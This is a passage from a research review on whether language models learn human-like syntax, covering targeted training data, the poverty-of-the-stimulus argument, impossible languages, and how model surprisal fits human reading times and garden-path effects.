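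Renduchintala and Bhatia also tried replacing smaller shares of the corpus, 0.1% and 0.01%. At 0.01%, the added text contains roughly 30 examples, each of which the network read 20 times, for about 600 readings in all. Accuracy on reconstruction still rose from 37.2% to 72.3%, while every other paradigm stayed within the range of the models without targeted text. On only_npi_scope, accuracy was 41.9% at 0.01%, 31.0% at 0.1% and 69.4% at the largest share, another sign of how noisy the scores are.

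These improvements barely change the overall score. If a model improved from 37.2% to 78.9% on one paradigm and stayed the same on the other 66, its average would rise by only 0.6 points. The nine targeted models scored 74.9% to 76.7% overall, against 74.8% for the baseline, so the added sentences did not lower the overall score.

### Did the model learn the rule or the pattern?

Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that a shortage of data is the main obstacle for eight of the nine paradigms, and that the composition of the text may matter more than its amount. The experiment shows that even a small network can come to favour most of these sentences once it has seen enough like them, but it doesn't show that the network learned the rules behind them.

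However, the training sentences followed the same patterns as the test. After a few dozen sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", a network could learn that "It's herself who" leads to a noun and almost never to a verb. This would be enough to pass the test without knowing what "herself" refers to. The other scores support this explanation. The scores of the model that learned reconstruction changed by no more than about 5 points on the other six paradigms that test Principle A, and by less than 1 point on the resistant one, principle_A_c_command.

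A better test would apply the same rule to a different sentence structure. In "The person Karen criticized was herself", the reflexive is again separated from its clause, and "The person who criticized Karen was herself" breaks the rule in the same way. A network that had learned the principle from the added sentences should also improve on this pair.

The resistant paradigm may have failed because of its examples. In "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", the reflexive has to match "actresses", and Alice is the attractor. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that the distance and the nearby noun make this too hard to learn from a small dose of examples. But their pattern requires only two nouns and a reflexive, and the nouns don't have to differ in number or gender. "The actress that thought about Alice healed herself" fits the pattern, but "herself" matches both nouns.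 If GPT-OSS wrote many sentences of that kind, they gave the network no evidence against the wrong rule, which is to match the reflexive to the nearest noun. Someone could check this by counting them.

Four of the eight improved paradigms ended between 41% and 52%, which is no better than guessing. On those, the added text weakened a preference for the ungrammatical sentence without producing a preference for the grammatical one. The test may be partly at fault. "Should Monica ever grin?" is a question and its partner, "Monica should ever grin", is a statement, so they don't express the same message, which Hu, Wilcox and colleagues made a condition for comparing probabilities fairly. People, who score 98%, ignore how common questions are when they judge grammar, but a model's probabilities reflect it.

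Nobody counted how often the nine constructions occur in the web text, because such counts are difficult. Their shortage is inferred from the fact that adding examples helped. For reconstruction, a rough check is possible. If FineWeb contained the construction at even the same rate as the targeted data, 30 examples per 100 million tokens, the GPT-2 trained on 10 billion tokens should have met it about 3,000 times. The network that read 30 examples 20 times met it only 600 times, yet the GPT-2 scored 36.2%. Either such sentences are rarer than that on the web, or the more common pattern that competes with them outweighs them. In both cases, more random text would be a slow remedy, since it adds the competing sentences in the same proportion.

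For only_npi_scope, a hundred times as much random text raised the score to 57.8%, not far below the 69.4% from targeted text. Adding more text is different from adding more of the relevant sentences, but for some rules ordinary text contains some of those sentences.

The paper's least controlled comparison is between the small GPT-2 trained with targeted text, which scored 78.9% on reconstruction, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which scored 49.6%. The models also differ in design, word-piece vocabulary, the languages and kinds of text they were trained on, and how often that text was repeated. Renduchintala and Bhatia acknowledge that they tested only one small network and don't know whether the method would work on models with billions of parameters.

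Targeted examples also require someone to know which constructions are missing. If examples of each construction replaced 1% of the corpus, a hundred constructions would replace all of it. At 0.01% each, they would take up only 1% of the corpus, but reconstruction is the only paradigm for which such a small share clearly worked.

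## Question formation and other rules that text shows only indirectly

Children learn some rules of syntax even though they rarely hear the sentences that show them directly. The standard example is the English yes/no question. "The man will leave" becomes "Will the man leave?", and a learner could conclude either that English speakers move the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "will", "can" or "did") to the front or that they move the auxiliary of the main clause.

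The two rules give the same result unless the subject contains a relative clause, as in "The man who can swim will leave." Moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Will the man who can swim leave?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the man who swim will leave?" Only questions formed from such sentences show a learner which rule is right. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that these questions make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. In the paper's own corpus of mostly transcribed speech, the share was 0.22%.

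Children learn the rule anyway. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children younger than about four and a half got such questions right 38% of the time, and older children, up to almost six, got them right 80% of the time. Chomsky argued from cases like this that children must be born with something that steers them to the right rule, since what they hear fits several. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Language models have no built-in grammar, so researchers can use them to test whether a learner can acquire the main-auxiliary rule from text alone, and how much text that takes.

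### Knowing a feature and preferring it

A model may be able to recognise a grammatical feature and still rely on a simpler cue. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured recognition and reliance separately in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They trained 12 versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and books. They also tested the published RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

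They then trained each model a little further to sort sentences into two groups, using examples that fitted two rules at once. In one task, every sentence in the "yes" group had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained "the", as in "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase." Sentences in the "no" group had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two features. "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" has a main verb ending in "-ing" but no "the", so a model that answers "yes" has adopted the grammatical rule. The 20 tasks paired four grammatical features with five surface features, such as sentence length and capital letters.

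When the examples fitted only one rule, most of the models sorted new sentences almost perfectly. Models trained on as little as 1 million words could therefore recognise some of the grammatical features, though two of the four features required 100 million words of training text. When the examples fitted both rules, only RoBERTa-base favoured the grammatical rule with any regularity, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time.

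Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a few of the sorting examples with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. Models that had learned from more text needed fewer of these examples to adopt that rule.

| Words of training text | Share of clarifying examples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Did not fully win even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
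| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already winning in some tasks at 0% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that more text improves a model's inductive bias as well as its store of examples. The last step is less controlled than the others, because RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages. The preference also depended on the competing cue, since the models rarely sorted sentences by length but readily sorted them by capital letters.

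### Depth and the language that children hear

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, tested question formation in versions of T5. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples of turning statements into questions. In every example, the first auxiliary was also the main one. They then gave each one statements with a relative clause in the subject and checked whether its question began with the main auxiliary.

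Mueller and Linzen first compared published T5 models that had all learned from about 34 billion words of web pages. Models with more parameters tended to do better, but the rank correlation between parameter count and accuracy was only 0.51. The placement of the parameters mattered more. Accuracy rose almost three times as steeply when parameters were added as extra layers as when they were used to widen the processing steps within each layer, and more than five times as steeply as when they were used to lengthen the list of numbers for each word. Mueller and Linzen suggest that a deep network can build small phrases in its lower layers and combine them into larger ones higher up, but they did not test this explanation. In the smaller models that they trained themselves, the benefit of depth ended at eight layers.

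The kind of text made a larger difference. Mueller and Linzen trained the same network on four kinds of text and measured how much of each it needed before it chose the main auxiliary more than half the time.

| Training text | Words needed |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of speech to children | 5 million |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 100 million |
| Web pages | 100 million |
| Ordinary Wikipedia | 1 billion |

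They summarise this as a saving of an order of magnitude, which is reasonable but rough. Apart from the transcripts, the corpora grew in tenfold steps, so the network may have needed anywhere from just over 10 million to 100 million words of web pages. Compared with ordinary Wikipedia, the saving was at least twentyfold.

Short sentences and a small vocabulary may make the structure of English easier to find, though the experiment could not separate their effects. Accuracy was 73% with the 5 million words of child-directed speech alone, 27% with 100 million words of Wikipedia alone, and 20% with the two combined. The speech helped only when it was not a small part of a larger corpus, much as the attachment of relative clauses in the artificial language depended on proportions and not on the number of examples.

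Mueller and Linzen also tested a second rule, turning active sentences into passive ones. The examples fitted both "move the object to the front" and "move the second noun to the front". These differ for "The salamander behind the ravens applauded the peacock", where the second noun is "ravens". With 100 million words of Wikipedia, the network moved the correct noun 98% of the time. The same text can therefore produce a strong preference for structure on one rule and hardly any on another.

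### Models trained on as much language as a child hears

Estimates of how many words children hear by age five range from 6 million to 60 million. Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared the leading entries with related studies. The best model trained on 100 million words scored 86% on BLiMP, close to the level of individual speakers. But BLiMP mostly covers common rules, and the models did much worse on the rarer ones behind the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

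The main test of those rules is PoSH-Bench, the collection of 4,500 minimal pairs that Yang and colleagues built. It covers four areas of grammar:

- **Question formation:** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is grammatical, and the version that moves "did" to the front is not.
- **Islands:** English allows "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
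- **Binding:** Principle A, the rule for reflexives such as "herself".
- **"Wanna":** English allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", where "who" is the person laughing.

Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks from scratch on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words of transcribed speech, film subtitles and simple stories. At the three smaller sizes, they also trained networks after removing the sentences that give direct evidence for the right rule. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows the original GPT-2, which has the same design as the larger networks in the study.

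| | 10 million words, evidence removed | 10 million, evidence kept | 50 million, evidence removed | 50 million, evidence kept | 100 million, evidence kept | GPT-2, 40 gigabytes of web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 55.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 64.9 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

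Bazin and colleagues give an overall score of 0.65 for GPT-2 at 10 million words. Yang and colleagues' own table gives 63.6% with the direct evidence removed and 60.3% with it kept. These averages obscure the main result. As the amount of text grew tenfold, question formation stayed near chance while scores on islands and binding rose.

Much more text does seem to help eventually. GPT-2 learned from billions of words and scored 78.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90% in every category. Neither comparison isolates the amount of text, since web pages differ from children's speech and GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-2 in many other ways. GPT-2's failure on "wanna", a word writers seldom use, shows that changing the kind of text can hurt performance.

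The test may also make question formation look slightly harder than it is. The printed examples have an emphatic "did" inside the relative clause ("who did read the book"), which is unusual in English and makes the correct sentence less probable.

Children also end up well ahead on binding. In one experiment, their accuracy rose from 57.5% at about four to 89.4% at about six. The best of Yang and colleagues' own networks, an LSTM, scored 75.9% after 100 million words, which is more than most children of six have heard. Yang and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, since the children acted out sentences or answered questions. The comparison also favors the models, because most of them read their training text several times, while a child, as Bazin and colleagues point out, hears each sentence once.

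Results conflict on whether child-directed speech helps. In Mueller and Linzen's experiment, 5 million words of it gave T5 a 73% preference for the main-auxiliary rule. But Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on 9.6 million words from the same collection of transcripts, CHILDES, and Bazin and colleagues report that the transformer followed the correct rule only 26% of the time and the LSTM only 15%. In another study that Bazin and colleagues review, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia both scored 61% on BLiMP.

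In Yang and colleagues' accuracy table, transformers trained on Wikipedia did better on question formation than those trained on child-friendly text at every size, by 4 to 9 points, although the paper's text says the opposite. The Wikipedia-trained models still reached only about 60% accuracy.

Model design may explain part of the disagreement. T5 learns by filling in missing stretches of text, with words visible on both sides, whereas GPT-2 and the models in Yedetore and colleagues' study predict from left to right. Mueller and Linzen also used a deeper network. Like T5, RoBERTa learns by filling in hidden words, and Mueller and Linzen cite a study by Philip Huebner and colleagues in which it judged grammar better after training on child-directed speech than on a similar amount of Wikipedia. But design doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Francesca Padovani and colleagues' study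 with 4.3 million words tested a RoBERTa model as well as GPT-2 and found no consistent benefit from child-directed speech.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that such models have neither refuted nor confirmed the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. If a network fails to learn a rule from 10 million words, that network lacks something a child has. This could be innate grammar, a better way of learning, or information that transcripts leave out, such as who is speaking and what the child is looking at.

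### Removing a construction and testing it afterwards

Question formation is an unusually hard case. For many other rules, a model can do without examples of the construction itself. Patil (2024), in *Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, tested this with a method called filtered-corpus training:

1. Choose a construction, such as subjects that contain a prepositional phrase ("a sketch of lights").
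2. Remove every sentence with that construction from the training text.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
4. Test it on the BLiMP pairs that depend on the construction, and compare it with a model trained on the full text.

The filtered model was never trained on "a sketch of lights doesn't appear", but it was trained on "a sketch doesn't appear" and on phrases like "of lights" after nouns that are not subjects. To pass the test, it has to combine the two patterns.

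Patil applied 15 filters, covering 31 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms, to LSTMs and transformers of about the same size. Overall, filtering lowered accuracy only slightly in both kinds of network. The transformers were better at predicting text in general but no better at grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that describes the same method, concludes that models can form sophisticated generalisations from indirect evidence alone.

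That conclusion holds for constructions whose parts are common elsewhere. It fits less well with rare constructions such as "It's herself who Karen criticized", on which Renduchintala and Bhatia's network improved only with direct examples. The average loss from filtering can also be small because some models already scored at chance, and filtering cannot lower those scores. In PoSH-Bench, for example, removing the direct evidence made no difference to question formation, but the networks had not learned the rule with the evidence either. The binding result is more informative, because the networks trained on 50 million words were clearly above chance without direct evidence.

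### A word order that the models never saw

English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" and not "fluffy two dogs". In 472 of the 576 languages in one survey, the adjective stands closest to the noun, then the number, then a demonstrative such as "these", so the order matches the way the meanings combine. People also seem to expect this order. In 2014, Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger taught volunteers an artificial language using only phrases with a single modifier. When the volunteers had to combine two modifiers, they chose the common order. The preference was strongest for a demonstrative with an adjective.

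Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, gave transformers a similar problem. They took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and rewrote every noun phrase that had two or more kinds of modifier, so that "these two dogs" became "these dogs" in one sentence and "two dogs" in another. They trained five models at each of three sizes (52, 110 and 350 million parameters) on the rewritten text, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to phrases like "these two dogs" and "two these dogs".

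| Parameters | Human-like order preferred, all pairs | Demonstrative with number only |
|---|---|---|
| 52 million | 76.0% | 94% |
| 110 million | 73.3% | 94% |
| 350 million | 70.0% | 80% |

Models of all three sizes preferred the human-like order well above chance. Adding parameters did not strengthen the preference, and the small decline in the overall figure was not statistically significant.

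The models' preferences went in the same direction as the volunteers', but their relative strengths differed. The models' preference was strongest for demonstratives with numbers and weakest for demonstratives with adjectives, where people's preference is strongest. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld also tested the idea that learners put a modifier close to the noun when the two often occur together. This correctly predicted the models' choices in only 52% to 54% of cases, so the source of the preference is still unknown.

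Some of it may come from a gap in the filter, which did not count "the" as a modifier. Phrases like "the two dogs" therefore stayed in the text, and a model that treats "these" like "the" could infer "these two dogs" from them. That can't be the whole explanation, because "the fluffy dogs" supports "these fluffy dogs" just as well, and the preference was weakest there. Still, such phrases are fairly strong indirect evidence. The volunteers had no such evidence within the artificial language, though they already spoke a language of their own.

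### Languages that no one could speak

If text leads a model towards human-like rules, the model should have trouble learning rules that no human language uses. Chomsky and others have argued that it would not, and that a system that learns possible and impossible languages equally well can't explain why people learn only the possible ones. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the first claim and found that small GPT-2 models learned scrambled versions of English less well than English itself.

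Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. They made artificial languages by applying fixed rules to about 10 million words of child-oriented English. In one language, a singular or plural marker comes four words after the verb, as in the invented example "The author write long books about cats S". In another, each sentence runs backwards from a random point. Others reorder all the words.

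They measured perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The table shows how much higher perplexity was, in percent, for the artificial language than for its unaltered counterpart.

| Change to English | GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
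|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker four words after the verb | +32.9% | +13.2% | +2.2% | +1.2% |
| Reversed from a random point | +9.9% | +6.9% | +5.5% | +2.9% |
| Every other word first, then the rest | +30.3% | +15.0% | +13.3% | +10.1% |
| Same shuffle for all sentences of one length | +58.3% | +36.6% | +21.8% | +17.0% |
| Random shuffle | +83.9% | +91.8% | +33.6% | +39.3% |

The larger models handled several of these languages almost as well as English. Only the random shuffle, which has no rule to learn, stayed hard. Jia and colleagues infer that large models rely less on syntax and more on meaning, which these languages preserve as long as the scrambling follows a rule.

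Llama and Qwen had already been trained on 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens before the experiments with artificial languages, so comparing them with GPT-2 mixes the effects of model size and amount of text. The Qwen models were all trained on the same amount of text, so they are a better test of size alone. Most of the improvement among them came in the step from 7 to 14 billion parameters, and it was small compared with the difference between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen.

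Prior training also matters because a model that already knows English can learn a scrambled version by working out how to undo the scrambling, as a person can learn to read a cipher. Chomsky's argument is instead about acquiring the scrambled language as a first language.

Perplexity, like average surprisal, is also a poor test of syntax here. Almost every word in the language with the delayed marker is ordinary English, so a model could often put the marker in the wrong place and still have nearly the same perplexity. Minimal pairs that differ only in where the marker stands would show whether the model had learned to count four words.

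Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that scaling steadily makes models more human-like. Its result is compatible with the earlier ones because the experiments measure different things. In Warstadt and colleagues' tasks, the examples fitted two rules, so the model's choice depended on its bias, which shifted towards grammar with more text. In the artificial languages, the examples fitted only the unnatural rule, and large models learned it with little extra difficulty. A bias can therefore grow stronger in ambiguous cases and still become easier to override with clear evidence.

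People seem to differ from large models mainly in the second respect. Scaling may therefore produce models that form English questions correctly but would have learned the first-auxiliary rule just as easily if the text had followed it. To test this, researchers could train the same network on English and on an altered English in which questions always move the first auxiliary, using several corpus sizes for each.

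## Human reading times and models trained on more text

The saved copies of the Pythia models would allow a clean test of how scaling affects relative clause attachment. Researchers have already used them to test how well a model predicts the time people take to read each word. The results are some of the best evidence that training on more text can make a language model less like a person.

### Scoring a model by how people read

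If Hale's theory is right and a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal, a model with human-like expectations should assign higher surprisal to words that people take longer to read.

Much of this research uses two collections of English reading times. For the Natural Stories Corpus, 181 people read ten stories, totaling about 10,000 words, and pressed a key to reveal each word. For the Dundee Corpus, an eye tracker followed 10 people as they read 67 newspaper editorials, totaling about 51,500 words. Researchers usually analyze the eye-tracking data with the same measure as in the Dutch experiment, which includes any time spent looking back.

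Long words take longer to read in any context, so researchers fit two regressions. The baseline predicts reading times from word length, the word's position in the sentence and, for eye tracking, details such as how far the eyes had just jumped. The other regression adds the model's surprisal. The model's score is the improvement in fit:

ΔLL = log L(baseline with surprisal) − log L(baseline)

L is the probability that a regression assigns to people's reading times. A higher ΔLL means that surprisal explains more of what the baseline leaves unexplained.

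Until about 2021, most studies found that models that predicted words better also scored higher on this test. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse for 17 transformers from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. In every family and on both corpora, the smallest model fit reading times best and the fit got steadily worse with size, a trend that was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons. Researchers call this inverse scaling.

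OPT models fit human reading times better than GPT-2 models of similar size, although they were trained on about 12 times as much text. This result initially suggested that more training text does not worsen the fit. But the two families were also trained on different kinds of text, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the amount.

### The peak at two billion tokens

A year later, in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler separated the effect of training text from that of model size. They measured how well surprisal from eight Pythia models predicted reading times at each saved point in training. On both corpora, most of the models fit best after 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and then got worse. At the peak, the number of parameters made no systematic difference, but by the end of training, at about 300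 billion tokens, each model fit worse than the next smaller one.

A model can also be too small to fit human reading times well. Oh and Schuler trained eight smaller transformers on about the first 20 billion tokens of the same text. The smallest improved until about 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, and models below a certain size ended up with a worse fit than slightly larger ones.

An English-speaking child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by age 12, and the models resemble readers most after roughly 20 times that amount. The exact position of this peak is uncertain because the regressions did not include word frequency, and adding it might move the peak. The test passages may also have appeared in the models' training data, but *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) found that such leaks do not explain the effect.

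### Rare words

Large models underestimate how long people spend on nouns, adjectives and especially names. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, traced this to word frequency. They used four model families and four reading corpora, and sorted the words of each corpus into five groups by frequency. On all four corpora, larger models' tendency to predict reading times less well was strongest for the rarest fifth of words. The larger models had much lower surprisal on these words than the smaller ones did, and predicted reading times that were too short.

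Because a large model's surprisals are lower overall, the regression assigns more milliseconds to each bit to match the average reading time. It then predicts times that are too long for common words, whose surprisals hardly differ between large and small models.

In the Pythia models, the problem starts after step 1,000 of training. In the first 256 steps, the models mainly learned to predict common words. From then until step 1,000, they also got better at predicting rarer words, and their errors on those words' reading times shrank. After that, they kept improving on rare words, but their errors on the reading times grew again, fastest in the largest models.

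Oh and colleagues cut the text before each word to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens to find out how large models predict rare words so well. Surprisal rose for every model, but it rose more for the larger ones, which evidently rely more on distant words. The larger models also had stronger associations between neighbouring words.

### Short-range statistics

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics about neighbouring words, such as bigram probabilities. If "spill" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus and "spill the" occurs 300 times, the bigram probability of "the" after "spill" is 30%. A trigram probability uses the two preceding words, and a unigram probability is the word's own frequency.

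They argue that the speed of reading leaves little time for a full analysis of the sentence to influence when the eyes move. The eyes usually stay on a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to start planning the next movement well before they leave, while it is still activating the meaning of the previous word.

The researchers first computed these statistics from six corpora of up to trillions of tokens and compared them with eye movements. Unigram and bigram surprisal generally had the highest correlation with reading times, and the correlation fell as the sequences got longer. For the short sequences, a larger corpus did not lower the correlation and may have raised it slightly, which is hard to explain if the amount of text itself is the problem.

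They then tested three families of neural models at many points in training. The closer a model's surprisals were to bigram surprisals, the better they matched the time readers first spent on each word. Across the saved copies, closeness to bigram surprisals and fit to reading times had a correlation of 0.97 or higher in all three families and on both reading corpora. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because copies of one model are not independent and any two quantities that rise early in training and fall later will be highly correlated. The best neural models also matched reading times slightly better than the raw counts did, so something besides these counts probably matters.

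### Memory beyond human limits

Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the mismatch to two kinds of memory. One is the models' long-term memory of their training text. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model predicts "Tupelo", while many readers have never learned this or have forgotten it. Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion words, 150,000 times as many as a 12-year-old has encountered. Models can memorise some passages after only a few exposures.

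The other is short-term memory of the current text. A transformer can access every earlier word in a long document, and its memory of those words doesn't fade. When a passage repeats, models can assign its words probabilities near 1, whereas people speed up much less the second time. Oh and Linzen suggest that this also helps explain why transformers make fewer agreement errors than people.

The evidence for the short-term part is mixed. Several studies found that models fit reading times better when researchers gave them only a few recent words or made their attention favour recent ones. However, *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that a transformer whose memory of earlier words fades learned language better but predicted reading times worse.

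Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary, since it comes mostly from correlations in ordinary text. They propose timing people as they read sentences about real facts and then asking whether they knew each fact. If long-term memory is the cause, large models should fit knowledgeable readers better than other readers. Consistent with this prediction, training on some biology or physics text improved a model's fit to readers with expertise in those subjects, but training on too much of it made the fit worse.

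The three explanations can all be partly right. Memorised facts would make rare names predictable, and learning them would move a model's predictions away from bigram statistics. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to test readers who know a rare name that its neighbouring words don't predict. If they still slow down at the name, short-range statistics are the better explanation.

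### The test in Chinese

All the evidence so far comes from English. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, repeated the experiment in Mandarin. They trained five transformers on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese web text, saved 40 copies of each, and scored them on three collections of eye movements.

The table gives ΔLL for the total time readers spent on each word, averaged over the copies from later in training. ΔLL depends on the number of observations, so only values in the same row are comparable.

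| What people read | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel (GECO-CN) | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports (HKP) | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages (MECO) | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Inverse scaling therefore appears in two of the three collections. On the news reports, the largest model fit reading times best after about 2.5 billion tokens, close to the English figure, and its score had fallen 24% by the end of training. Its score fell 85% on the encyclopedia-style passages and only 3% on the novel.

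The bigram and trigram account explains part of this. The models' fit to reading times fell on the news reports and the encyclopedia-style passages as their surprisals moved away from trigram statistics. But the largest model's surprisals moved as far from those statistics on the novel as on the news reports, and its fit to reading times on the novel barely fell.

Zhu and colleagues consider genre a possible reason, since the novel was the only narrative. Genre can't be the whole explanation, because Oh and colleagues found inverse scaling among English readers of the same Agatha Christie novel. The Chinese models were also small by comparison, with at most 1.4 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training text, so a decline might still appear at a larger scale.

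### Sentences that mislead the reader

Ordinary stories and news contain few sentences with difficult syntax, so psycholinguists also use garden-path sentences. In "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", most readers first take the girl to be feeding the lamb. At "remained" they have to reinterpret the sentence, because the girl is the one being fed. Adding "who was" before "fed" prevents this misreading. The garden-path effect is the extra time that people need without those words.

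In 2021, Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen found that surprisal from language models severely underestimates this effect. Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues confirmed it in 2024 with 2,000 participants. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, summarise the calculation:

1. On sentences like the one about the girl, people took more than 300 milliseconds longer over "remained" and the next two words when "who was" was missing.
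2. GPT-2's surprisal for those three words was about 4 bits higher in the misleading version.
3. In general, each extra bit of GPT-2 surprisal adds about 2 milliseconds of reading time.
4. Surprisal therefore predicts a delay of 4 × 2 = 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

At 2 milliseconds per bit, a delay of 300 milliseconds would need 150 extra bits. If three words shared those bits equally, each would have to be about a quadrillion times less probable in the misleading version. No realistic amount of text would teach a model that such words are so unlikely, and models of many sizes and designs underestimate the delay.

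One possible reason is that a model can keep more analyses of a sentence in play than a person can. The probability of the next word is an average over the possible analyses s of the words so far, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(next word) = Σ P(next word | s) · P(s)

Suppose a model gives the wrong analysis of "The girl fed the lamb" a probability of 99% and the right one 1%. The next word, "remained", has a probability of 0.0001 under the wrong analysis and 0.05 under the right one. The weighted average is about 0.0006, a surprisal of 10.7 bits. A reader who had dropped the right analysis would have a surprisal of 13.3 bits.

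Timkey and colleagues tested this idea with recurrent neural network grammars. Because these networks build a tree diagram for each analysis, the researchers could set a limit of between 1 and 1,000 analyses. Allowing fewer analyses produced larger garden-path effects, but they were still far smaller than those in humans, even when the researchers removed every correct analysis by hand. In the invented example, too, the difference is only 2.6 bits, or about 5 milliseconds.

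Weighting syntax more heavily doesn't close the gap either. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, estimated separately how predictable the next word is and how predictable its syntactic role is. The predicted slowdowns were larger, but still much smaller than those of human readers. Many researchers conclude that rebuilding the sentence's structure takes extra effort, which surprisal doesn't measure. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) argues for a related view, that the difficulty comes from changes in what readers believe about a sentence's structure, regardless of the particular words.

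Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, defend surprisal as an explanation of these effects. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on garden-path sentences so that the models' surprisals matched people's reading times. The fine-tuned models predicted the slowdown in new sentences with different ambiguous verbs, and in types of garden path that they had not been trained on. They also fit reading times for ordinary text better than before and kept their general language ability.

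This shows that some model's surprisals can account for garden paths, so the failure may lie in the models and not in the theory. It also weakens the theory, as Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge when they ask what evidence could then refute it. The improvement came from a training signal supplied by readers, as Davis and van Schijndel had suggested for relative clauses, and adding more ordinary text would not supply that signal.

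### Too weak, too strong and in between

Reading times show where people struggle but not whether they end up with the right meaning. *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?* (Cao and Schuler, 2025) tests how models finish a sentence whose last words have just ruled out the tempting reading, such as "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill". A grammatical ending has to treat "the bill" as the subject of a new clause, for example by adding "was fair". Across five model families and 30 sentences, larger models wrote fewer grammatical endings.

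A follow-up experiment suggests that larger models more often treat the second "that" as a typing error and continue as if it weren't there, with endings such as "in two weeks". This reading is reasonable, since real text contains many typing errors and few sentences like this one, but it is wrong. The result covers only one type of garden path.

Comprehension questions allow a broader comparison. Amouyal and colleagues compared models with people on questions about hard sentences and easier versions of them. "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain" is hard because the two people are easy to confuse. Replacing "the barber" with "you" makes it easier. A model follows the human pattern if it is more accurate on the easier version.

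Models tended to perform differently on the two versions only in a middle range of ability. The weakest were equally poor on both, and the strongest were equally good on both. For the banker sentences, this range covered the Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion models were too weak, and the 14 billion and 32 billion models were too strong. The range moved with the difficulty of the sentence, so no single size is the most human-like.

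Amouyal and colleagues found few exceptions, but their rule is easy to satisfy. A model counts as an exception only if it breaks the human pattern while both a smaller and a larger model of its family follow it. A family also fits the rule if all its models follow the pattern, as the Qwen and Llama models did on one type of garden path. The comparison is also based only on whether accuracy was higher on the hard or the easy version of a sentence, not on by how much. Exceptions were most common for sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where people were right only 13% of the time on the hard version and 19% on the easy one.

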